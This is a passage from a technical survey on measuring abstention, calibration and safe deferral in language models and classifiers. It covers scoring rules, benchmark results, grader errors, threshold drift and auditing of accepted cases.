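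Authors write the rule on different scales. In their experiments for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for an abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses $1-t$, $-t$ and 0, so answering has an expected score of $p-t$. Apart from a term that depends only on whether the answer is right, this version is the threshold loss that underlies the Brier score and log loss. At any one threshold, all three scales rank models in the same order. Averages over several thresholds can rank them differently, because on the penalty scale a single threshold of 0.9 can outweigh all the others.

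### How four frontier models scored

Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with and without a stated rule. They published accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. Subtracting the score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which produces the breakdown below.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score at penalty 1, rule unstated | Score at penalty 1, rule stated |
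|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last by accuracy. When wrong answers are penalized but the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, it overtakes GPT-5 and Grok 4 because it declined a third of the questions. Once the prompt states the penalty, those two models abstain more and overtake it again. Scores under an unstated penalty therefore measure how cautious a model is by default, while stating the penalty tests how well the model adjusts to it. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and warn that theirs was not a controlled comparison of models.

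They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score at penalty 1 from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who selects models by accuracy would reject it.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores even though the prompt stated the rule. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. A program that always replies "I don't know" gets 0 and beats all four, so a penalty score means little unless coverage is reported with it.

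Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another limit of stated rules. Users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a model that follows one in a test may still guess in ordinary use. This limit matters less for a deferral system, whose operator can put the threshold in every prompt.

### Whether abstention follows the stated threshold

A model may abstain more because the prompt mentions abstaining, regardless of the threshold the prompt states. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of mentioning abstention from the effect of the threshold in twelve checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. All the prompts in the main comparison stated a threshold, and some also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

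At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by less than one percentage point with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

Moon also checked whether decisions on individual questions were consistent across thresholds, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A model whose beliefs don't change with the threshold should never decline a question at 0.5 and answer it at 0.9. One checkpoint made inconsistent decisions of this sort on up to 40% of the questions.

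Poor self-knowledge was not the only cause. In another test, Moon gave the models a proposed answer and its probability of being correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

An alternative is to make the model answer every question and apply the threshold outside it, to a recalibrated confidence score. Coverage then can't rise as the threshold rises. Moon did this with P(True). It clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5 when the labelled questions used for recalibration came from the test set itself. But it did worse than the line at a threshold of 0.75 when those questions came from a different trivia dataset than the test questions.

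All these models are small. The four frontier models did abstain more at higher thresholds, so we can't conclude from Moon's results that large models fail to follow the rule. The results do show that a high abstention rate is no evidence that a model follows it.

### GracefulRL

Developers can also train a model to abstain. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, reward a right answer with 1, an abstention with $c$ and a wrong answer with 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward often collapsed, and some models ended up abstaining on every problem. Once a model almost always abstains, it sees so few successes that training barely changes it. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

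$$(1-c)\ln P(\text{right})+c\,\ln\big(1-P(\text{wrong})\big)$$

The first term falls without limit as right answers disappear, which pushes the model away from constant abstention.

The number $c$ is a softer threshold than $t$. Suppose a model solves a certain problem with fixed probability $p$ on each attempt. Under this formula, the best policy is always to attempt the problem if $p$ is at least $c$, and otherwise to attempt it with probability $(1-c)/(1-p)$. For $c=0.8$ and $p=0.1$, the model should still try 22% of the time, whereas under the penalty rule it should always abstain.

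Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems at five values of $c$. The prompt included an instruction about caution, ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing", but never stated the value of $c$. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by 3.1 percentage points. These problems all have answers, so the experiment tests the second reason to abstain.

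They then ran the model on 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, 44.7% of them unanswerable. Average F1 rose from 0.472 at $c=0.2$ to 0.677 at $c=0.8$, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a similar model with ordinary training. The increase suggests that caution learned on mathematics carries over to other subjects, but always abstaining would give an F1 of about 0.62 on this mix. The ordinary model is below that level, and the most cautious setting is only slightly above it. (The published figures are averages over 20 datasets, so the comparison is approximate.)

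Arora and colleagues also counted only an exact "I don't know" as an abstention for the trained model, but used a judge model to identify the ordinary model's abstentions. The trained model's prompt also offered "I don't know" as a possible reply. If the ordinary model's prompt didn't, the wording may explain part of the gap, because one line changed abstention so much in Moon's experiments.

Arora and colleagues point out that a fault in AbstentionBench puts their model at a disadvantage. The benchmark labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable, so F1 counts it as a mistake when a model abstains on a hard but solvable problem that it would have got wrong. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring both kinds of question with the penalty rule and counting any definite answer to an unanswerable question as wrong. A model that abstains on a hard question it would have got wrong then avoids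 the penalty.

### Errors in grading

Every result above depends on a program or model that labels each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. AbstentionBench's judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If it mislabeled 12% of abstentions and 12% of other replies, a true recall of $r$ would appear as $0.12+0.76r$, and a real 10-point difference between two models would shrink to 7.6 points.

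The errors can't be spread that evenly, though, because measured recall would then never fall below 12%, and on MediQ it was almost zero. Uneven errors are worse, since they can favour one model over another. The human-labelled sample contained replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B but none from reasoning models, so it doesn't show how well the judge handles long replies that express doubt and then give an answer.

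Moon compared two graders with human labels on 240 random replies. The main grader, a language model, agreed with the labels 97.1% of the time. A simpler program, which looked for an accepted answer and for an abstention phrase in the first sentence, agreed 83.8% of the time. Using the program instead would have reversed two of the study's seven planned conclusions. Exact matching takes little compute and is reproducible, but it can reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* warns that model graders may accept wrong bluffs.

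High penalties magnify these mistakes. With a penalty of 9, a right answer that the grader marks wrong scores −9 instead of 1, a loss of 10 points. If this happens on 1% of questions, the average score falls by 0.10, a large part of the 0.25 that the model in the earlier example earned at the same penalty.

Answer length can bias both the grade and the confidence score. Suppose a model gives 500 short answers and 500 long ones, and 80% of each are right. Its confidence score is the product of the token probabilities, which in this example depends only on length and is lower for long answers. The score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers is therefore 0.5. Now suppose the grader marks a quarter of the right long answers as wrong because they don't match the expected wording. The measured AUROC rises to about 0.62, even though the score is no better at detecting answers that are actually wrong.

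| | Graded right | Graded wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, high confidence | 400 | 100 |
| Long answers, low confidence | 300 | 200 |

The measured AUROC is now 0.62, although the score contains no information about correctness. This score could rank above one that identifies some errors but doesn't depend on length. A larger test set would not reduce the bias. The evaluator has to label a sample of short and long answers by hand and check whether the grader makes more mistakes on one group than the other.

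## Finding out which metrics predict safe deferral in use

All the measures so far come from test sets with known answers. The operator of a deferral system wants to know which of them, computed before release, would have predicted the silent failures and system error that followed. A direct test would take many systems and go through these steps:

1. Compute accuracy, ECE, a proper score, failure AUROC and AUGRC for each system before its release.
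2. Fix each system's threshold in advance.
3. Measure silent failures and system error in use, by checking a random sample of the cases each system accepted.
4. See which measure ranks the systems most like their later failures do, and whether it does better than accuracy alone.

A test of whether a metric predicts safe deferral in use is limited more by the number of systems than by the number of cases. With 20 systems and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the metric could be nearly useless or good.

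None of the studies here tested which metrics predict safe deferral in use. They computed the metrics and the deferral results on the same archived data, and most compared only a few models. They can still show which metrics could predict safe deferral at all.

### The gap to ideal selection

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a system with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but accepts every right answer before any wrong one. The ideal system's accuracy on accepted cases is 1 until coverage exceeds its overall accuracy, and then equals overall accuracy divided by coverage. The selective-classification gap at coverage $c$ is the ideal system's accuracy on accepted cases minus the real system's. Averaged over all coverages, this gap equals excess AURC.

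Part of the gap comes from ranking. If $r$ is the true chance that a prediction is right given its input, $A_c$ the set of accepted cases and $A_c^*$ the equally large set with the highest $r$, then

$$\Delta(c)=\big(\text{ideal}-\mathbb{E}[r\mid A_c^*]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid A_c^*]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid A_c]\big)$$

The second bracket is the ranking error. The hospital classifier, for example, gives everyone a score of 0.8 but is right for 90% of adults and 70% of children. At 50% coverage, accuracy is 100% with ideal ranking, 80% if cases are accepted at random, and 90% if only adults are accepted. Half of the 20-point gap between random and ideal is therefore ranking error, and no ranking based on age group could remove the other half.

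Rabanser and Papernot propose bounding the gap by a sum of five terms: unpredictable outcomes, a model too weak for the task, ranking error, sampling noise, and a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift. These terms are a useful guide to the gap's causes, but their published formulas don't always bound it. Suppose the right answer to every question is "yes" with probability 0.4, and a classifier always answers "yes". At 40% coverage, its gap is 0.60, but the published terms add up to 0.40. Defining the second term as the accuracy lost relative to the best possible classifier would add the missing 0.20. Even then, the sum is only an upper bound, so evaluators can't treat the terms as shares of the gap.

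### When recalibration changes the order

Recalibration can reduce the ranking error only if it changes the order of the cases. With two classes, temperature scaling can't change that order. If $m$ is the difference between the two raw outputs, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, which rises with $m$ at every temperature $T$.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can swap two cases. Rabanser and Papernot give this example:

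| | Raw outputs | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second input | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At a low temperature, confidence depends mostly on the closest rival, which for the second input is only 0.1 behind. At a high temperature, more distant rivals also count, and the second input's other rival is far behind.

Such swaps can happen more often than Rabanser and Papernot suggest. They argue that swaps need finely tuned outputs, because the two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures. But in the example, every temperature above about 1.7 gives the new order, so the order changes whenever the crossing lies between 1 and the fitted temperature. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is small. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of three kinds of network but left excess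 AURC largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most, though averaging also changes the predictions, and excess AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

This helps explain a disagreement they cite. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration may make abstention worse, while Galil and colleagues, who studied 523 ImageNet classifiers, found in 2023 that temperature scaling can improve it. With 1,000 classes, changing the temperature can change how cases rank by confidence, for better or worse, and other kinds of calibration can reorder them much more. Both results are therefore possible, and the change in ECE doesn't determine which one occurs.

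Isotonic regression and histogram binning can also create ties, so a system may defer less well after a recalibration that lowered its ECE.

### Tests that recalibrate a single score

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) fine-tuned seven language models to find vulnerable or defective code and compared 13 uncertainty signals. They measured deferral by the accuracy on accepted cases, averaged over all coverage levels, which is 1 minus AURC.

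On the vulnerability task, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the CodeBERT model's entropy signal from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the average accuracy stayed near 0.754. Random rejection would give 0.633 and a perfect ranking 0.923, so the signal achieved about 40% of the possible gain from ranking both before and after recalibration. Isotonic regression can create ties but doesn't otherwise change the order of the cases, so only ties could have changed the average accuracy. The experiment confirms this but provides little evidence about whether better-calibrated systems defer better.

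The same average, near 0.754, also appeared for several signals whose ECEs ranged from 11.9% to over 35%. Because the task has only two classes, the largest probability determines both its lead over the other one and the entropy, so all three signals rank the cases in the same order. Their matching averages are therefore not independent evidence.

The four-class defect task gives a more informative comparison. After isotonic regression, a signal called mutual information had an ECE between 0.10% and 0.95%. Its average accuracy among accepted cases was 0.772 to 0.843, compared with 0.915 to 0.928 for the stronger signals. The seven models were right on 76% to 85% of all cases, so deferring by mutual information was roughly as good as deferring at random. An evaluator who chose signals by ECE would still have chosen mutual information. This signal comes close, in real data, to the invented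 extreme of Model A, with its constant score of 0.80.

Temperature scaling sometimes raised ECE in this study, for instance from 14.6% to 20.3% for CodeBERT's largest probability. This is not a fair test of ordinary temperature scaling, because Rathnasuriya and Yang divided the uncertainty score itself by a constant, whereas the usual method divides the raw outputs before the softmax.

### Comparing different scores

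A better test compares scores that order the cases differently. Maganti (2026) did this in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, using a network that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina and hands uncertain pixels to a person. One uncertainty measure came from Monte Carlo dropout and the other from test-time augmentation, which flips and rotates the photograph and measures how much the predictions vary. Both versions had an ECE of 0.035, but the AUROC for detecting wrong pixels was 0.722 with dropout and 0.881 with augmentation.

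Maganti combined each measure with three deferral rules. One used a fixed threshold for all images, another deferred the most uncertain quarter of each image, and a third multiplied the uncertainty by a number that is larger when the predicted probability is close to 0.5. The table's last column is calculated from the published error and deferral rates.

| Uncertainty and rule | Pixels deferred | Selective risk | Silent failures among all pixels |
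|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, fixed threshold | 33.4% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Dropout, quarter of each image | 25.0% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Dropout, weighted by closeness to 0.5 | 10.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Augmentation, fixed threshold | 13.2% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Augmentation, quarter of each image | 25.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Augmentation, weighted by closeness to 0.5 | 12.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

When both methods defer a quarter of each image, augmentation leaves about a third as many silent failures. AUROC predicted this difference, but ECE did not. ECE was unlikely to, because it was computed on the predicted vessel probability, while the system used a separate uncertainty score to decide what to defer. Evaluators should always compute the metrics on the score to which the threshold will be applied.

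The deferral rule also mattered. With dropout, the weighted rule deferred a third as many pixels as the fixed threshold and let through slightly fewer errors. A metric computed on the uncertainty score alone can't predict that difference. But the comparison covers two methods and 20 test images, and the rules deferred at different rates, so part of the spread in selective risk comes from differences in coverage.

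Maganti also concludes that calibration is the wrong target for deferral, because temperature scaling left both AUROCs unchanged. But temperature scaling raised ECE in this experiment, from 0.035 to 0.043 with dropout and to 0.039 with augmentation, so the results can't show how better calibration would affect deferral.

### Accuracy as a predictor

Accuracy explains some apparent differences in ranking. Rabanser and Papernot tested two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 on ARC-Challenge and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They report a smaller gap for the larger model. The last column shows each excess AURC divided by its value for a random order.

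| | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ARC | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| 12 billion parameters, ARC | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| 4 billion parameters, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| 12 billion parameters, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger model doesn't rank its answers any better. Its gap is smaller because it makes fewer errors, which helps deferral but is already reflected in accuracy. Researchers have to rule out this explanation before concluding that a confidence metric predicts silent failures.

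An evaluator can check whether a confidence score leaves ranking information unused by training a second network to predict errors from the model's internal features. Rabanser and Papernot did this for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the second network added little information to the confidence scores. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models, it added a lot to the ordinary softmax score but much less to the score of an averaged group of networks.

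They are wrong to treat a large advantage for the second network as proof of poor ranking. Model B ranks its answers perfectly, yet a network that predicted Model B's errors exactly would still have a large advantage, purely from correcting Model B's overconfidence. The evaluator should therefore recalibrate the model's own scores before making the comparison.

### A study in which calibration seemed to matter

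Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, reach the opposite conclusion from the code and retina studies. They trained models to detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records, chest X-rays or both. The models deferred the patients with the most uncertain predictions. Performance after deferral tended to be worse for conditions with higher calibration error among the patients who had them. This rank correlation was statistically significant for each of three model designs.

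Their class-specific error differs from the usual calibration error because they compute it only on patients who turned out to have the condition. Suppose a condition affects 7% of patients and a model gives every patient a probability of 0.07. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the error is 93% among the patients with the condition and 7% among the others. The main model, MedFuse, came close to this pattern on one of the 25 conditions, with an overall ECE of 1.05% and class-specific errors of 89.6% and 7.2%. The measure is high when a condition is rare and the model's probabilities don't separate patients who have it from those who don't, so it mostly reflects refinement, which the other studies also suggest should matter.

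Selective AUROC, the measure of deferral, has a similar problem because it can fall when deferral works. It is the AUROC among the patients the model keeps, which Lechuga López and colleagues average over thresholds. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 patients a 0.40 probability of having a condition and 900 patients a probability of 0.067, so that 40 patients in the first group and 60 in the second have it. The model defers the first group because uncertainty is highest near 0.5.

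| | No deferral | The 100 most uncertain deferred |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC among the patients it keeps | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Patients with the condition that the model misses | 100 | 60 |

The doctor now sees 40 of the 100 patients with the condition, but this is a failure by selective AUROC because the remaining patients all have the same score. The number of missed patients is the better outcome measure for deferral.

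The comparison of whole models agrees with the other studies. Here are five of the eight that Lechuga López and colleagues report:

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records only | 1.4% | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| X-rays only | 9.4% | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| MedFuse | 2.1% | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 2.0% | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse with extra weight on rare conditions | 4.9% | 0.742 | 0.764 |

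The model with the lowest ECE had the worst selective AUROC. Giving rare conditions extra weight during training more than doubled ECE but produced the best selective AUROC. This weighting raises the predicted probabilities and so changes which patients fall near 0.5, which may explain the gain. Ordinary AUROC ranks the eight models in nearly the same order as selective AUROC, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. But the two measures are closely related and come from the same patients, and four of the eight models are versions of MedFuse.

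### Why these studies can't show the value of calibration

In all four studies, the deferral measure either covers every threshold or uses a threshold fitted to labelled cases. With Models A and B, calibration mattered when the operator took the scores literally, by deriving a threshold of 0.85 from costs. This benefit can't appear in a study that never applies a threshold derived that way. The results therefore show only that calibration is irrelevant to safe deferral when someone fits the threshold to enough labelled cases that resemble the later ones.

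Even when deferral uses a literal threshold, the overall ECE may be the wrong metric. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, fitted one temperature to each of their language models, which choose among listed options in four subject areas. This lowered the overall ECE but raised the ECE in some areas. An operator who used the models mainly in one of the areas where ECE rose, with a literal threshold, could have made deferral worse by recalibrating.

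### Low target error rates

Ranking metrics can also mislead when the permitted error rate is low. In the comparison of AURC and AUGRC, Model D has better failure AUROC and AUGRC than Model C. But with a selective risk limit of 1%, Model C can act on 51% of cases, because it makes no errors in its most confident half. Model D can't act on any useful share, because even its most confident cases have a 5% error rate.

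The most relevant metric before release is coverage at the permitted risk, or risk at the planned coverage. Estimating either takes more labelled cases than estimating AUROC, because both depend on a few confident errors. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that the gains from deferral could level off and become unstable once the system rejected most cases.

### Threshold drift

Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of a system's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Harder inputs then raise the error rate from 10% to 30%, but the scores separate right from wrong answers as well as before.

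| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | same | same |
| Coverage | 83% | 69% |
| Selective risk | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Silent failures among all cases | 2% | 6% |

Silent failures have tripled without any change in ranking quality, so a stable AUROC under shift doesn't show that a threshold remains safe. Maganti tested the retina model on photographs from two other collections. The AUROC for detecting errors with test-time augmentation stayed above 0.83, although the overlap between predicted and true vessels fell by 6 to 7 points. Maganti calls the decision layer robust, but supporting that conclusion also requires the error rate at the old threshold. FD-Shifts, the benchmark of failure detection under shift, has the same limitation because it uses AURC, which averages over all thresholds.

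Ranking can get worse too. Rabanser and Papernot corrupted photographs to varying degrees and tested a cancer classifier on tissue images from a different hospital. As the shift grew, accuracy among accepted cases fell further below the ideal curve.

Coverage is easy to monitor because it needs no labels. A fall from 83% to 69% would show up within a few hundred cases. But monitoring coverage alone can miss failures, because a shift that makes the system assign high confidence to wrong answers can leave coverage unchanged or even raise it.

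The released model may also differ slightly from the tested one. Yan and Guo found that merging the trained additions into a model, or storing its weights at lower precision, changed 0.4% to 1.1% of its top answers while accuracy stayed the same. Many of these changes probably affect near-ties that a system would defer anyway, but when the permitted risk is 1%, the evaluator should still compute the final metrics on the exact version users will get.

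### A randomised trial in live use

CoDoC's results on mammograms came from old records, but the Swedish MASAI trial used an AI score in actual screening. The AI system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in early 2026.

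| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers, which appear after a negative screening and before the next one, are the closest thing in screening to silent failures. Their rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 1.18. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't establish a decrease. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

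This is strong evidence that a score can direct radiologists' work without a large loss of safety, but almost no evidence of which metric would have predicted the result. The trial tested one AI system with one set of cut-offs, so there was no variation in ECE or AUROC to compare with the outcomes. A radiologist also read every mammogram, so the system never acted alone. The radiologists could see information from the AI system while reading, so the trial can't separate the benefit of that help from the benefit of sending the right mammograms to a second reader.

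In live data, a case's score often determines whether anyone learns of an error. The trial avoided this problem because interval cancers come to light whatever score a woman received. Most deferral systems lack follow-up that is independent of the score.

### Auditing accepted cases

When a system defers a case, a person answers it, and the operator can compare that answer with the model's. Usually nobody checks the cases the system accepts, so the labelled cases are mostly the deferred ones. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias.

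Suppose a system accepts 80% of cases with a selective risk of 2%, and its records of deferred cases show that it would have been wrong on 25% of them. The true error rate over all cases is 6.6%. If selective risk later rises to 6%, the records of deferred cases may not change. Computing ECE or failure AUROC from these records doesn't help, because they contain no high-confidence cases.

To measure silent failures, the operator has to audit accepted cases at random. Every accepted case needs a known, positive chance of selection, including the most confident ones, and the reviewer should answer without seeing the model's answer. If case $i$ has a selection probability of $\pi_i$ and $e_i$ is 1 for an error, an unbiased estimate of selective risk is

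$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{accepted}}}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

The operator can therefore check doubtful cases more often. Suppose a system accepts 20,000 cases near the threshold, with an error rate of 4%, and 60,000 more confident cases, with an error rate of 0.5%. The true selective risk is 1.4%. An audit of 500 cases from each group would find errors in about 2.3% of the sample, but weighting each case by the inverse of its selection probability gives an expected estimate of 1.4%. The standard error of this estimate is 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for 1,000 cases drawn evenly. Auditing only the cases near the threshold would halve the work, but it would miss the group that contains more than a quarter of the errors.

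An audit needs enough cases to detect a change in risk. Suppose the operator checks 1,000 accepted cases, drawn uniformly at random, and raises an alarm at 16 or more errors. A system with a true risk of 1% triggers the alarm about 5% of the time, and one whose risk has doubled to 2% triggers it about 84% of the time. With 200 cases and an alarm at 5 or more errors, the false-alarm rate is also about 5%, but the audit detects the doubling only about 37% of the time.

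Reviewers' mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary test set, because accepted errors are rare. If a reviewer wrongly marks 1% of right answers as errors, a true risk of 1% appears as almost 2%. Since few errors are reported, a second reviewer can check them all. The second reviewer also has to recheck a random sample of the answers the first marked as right, to estimate how many errors the first missed.
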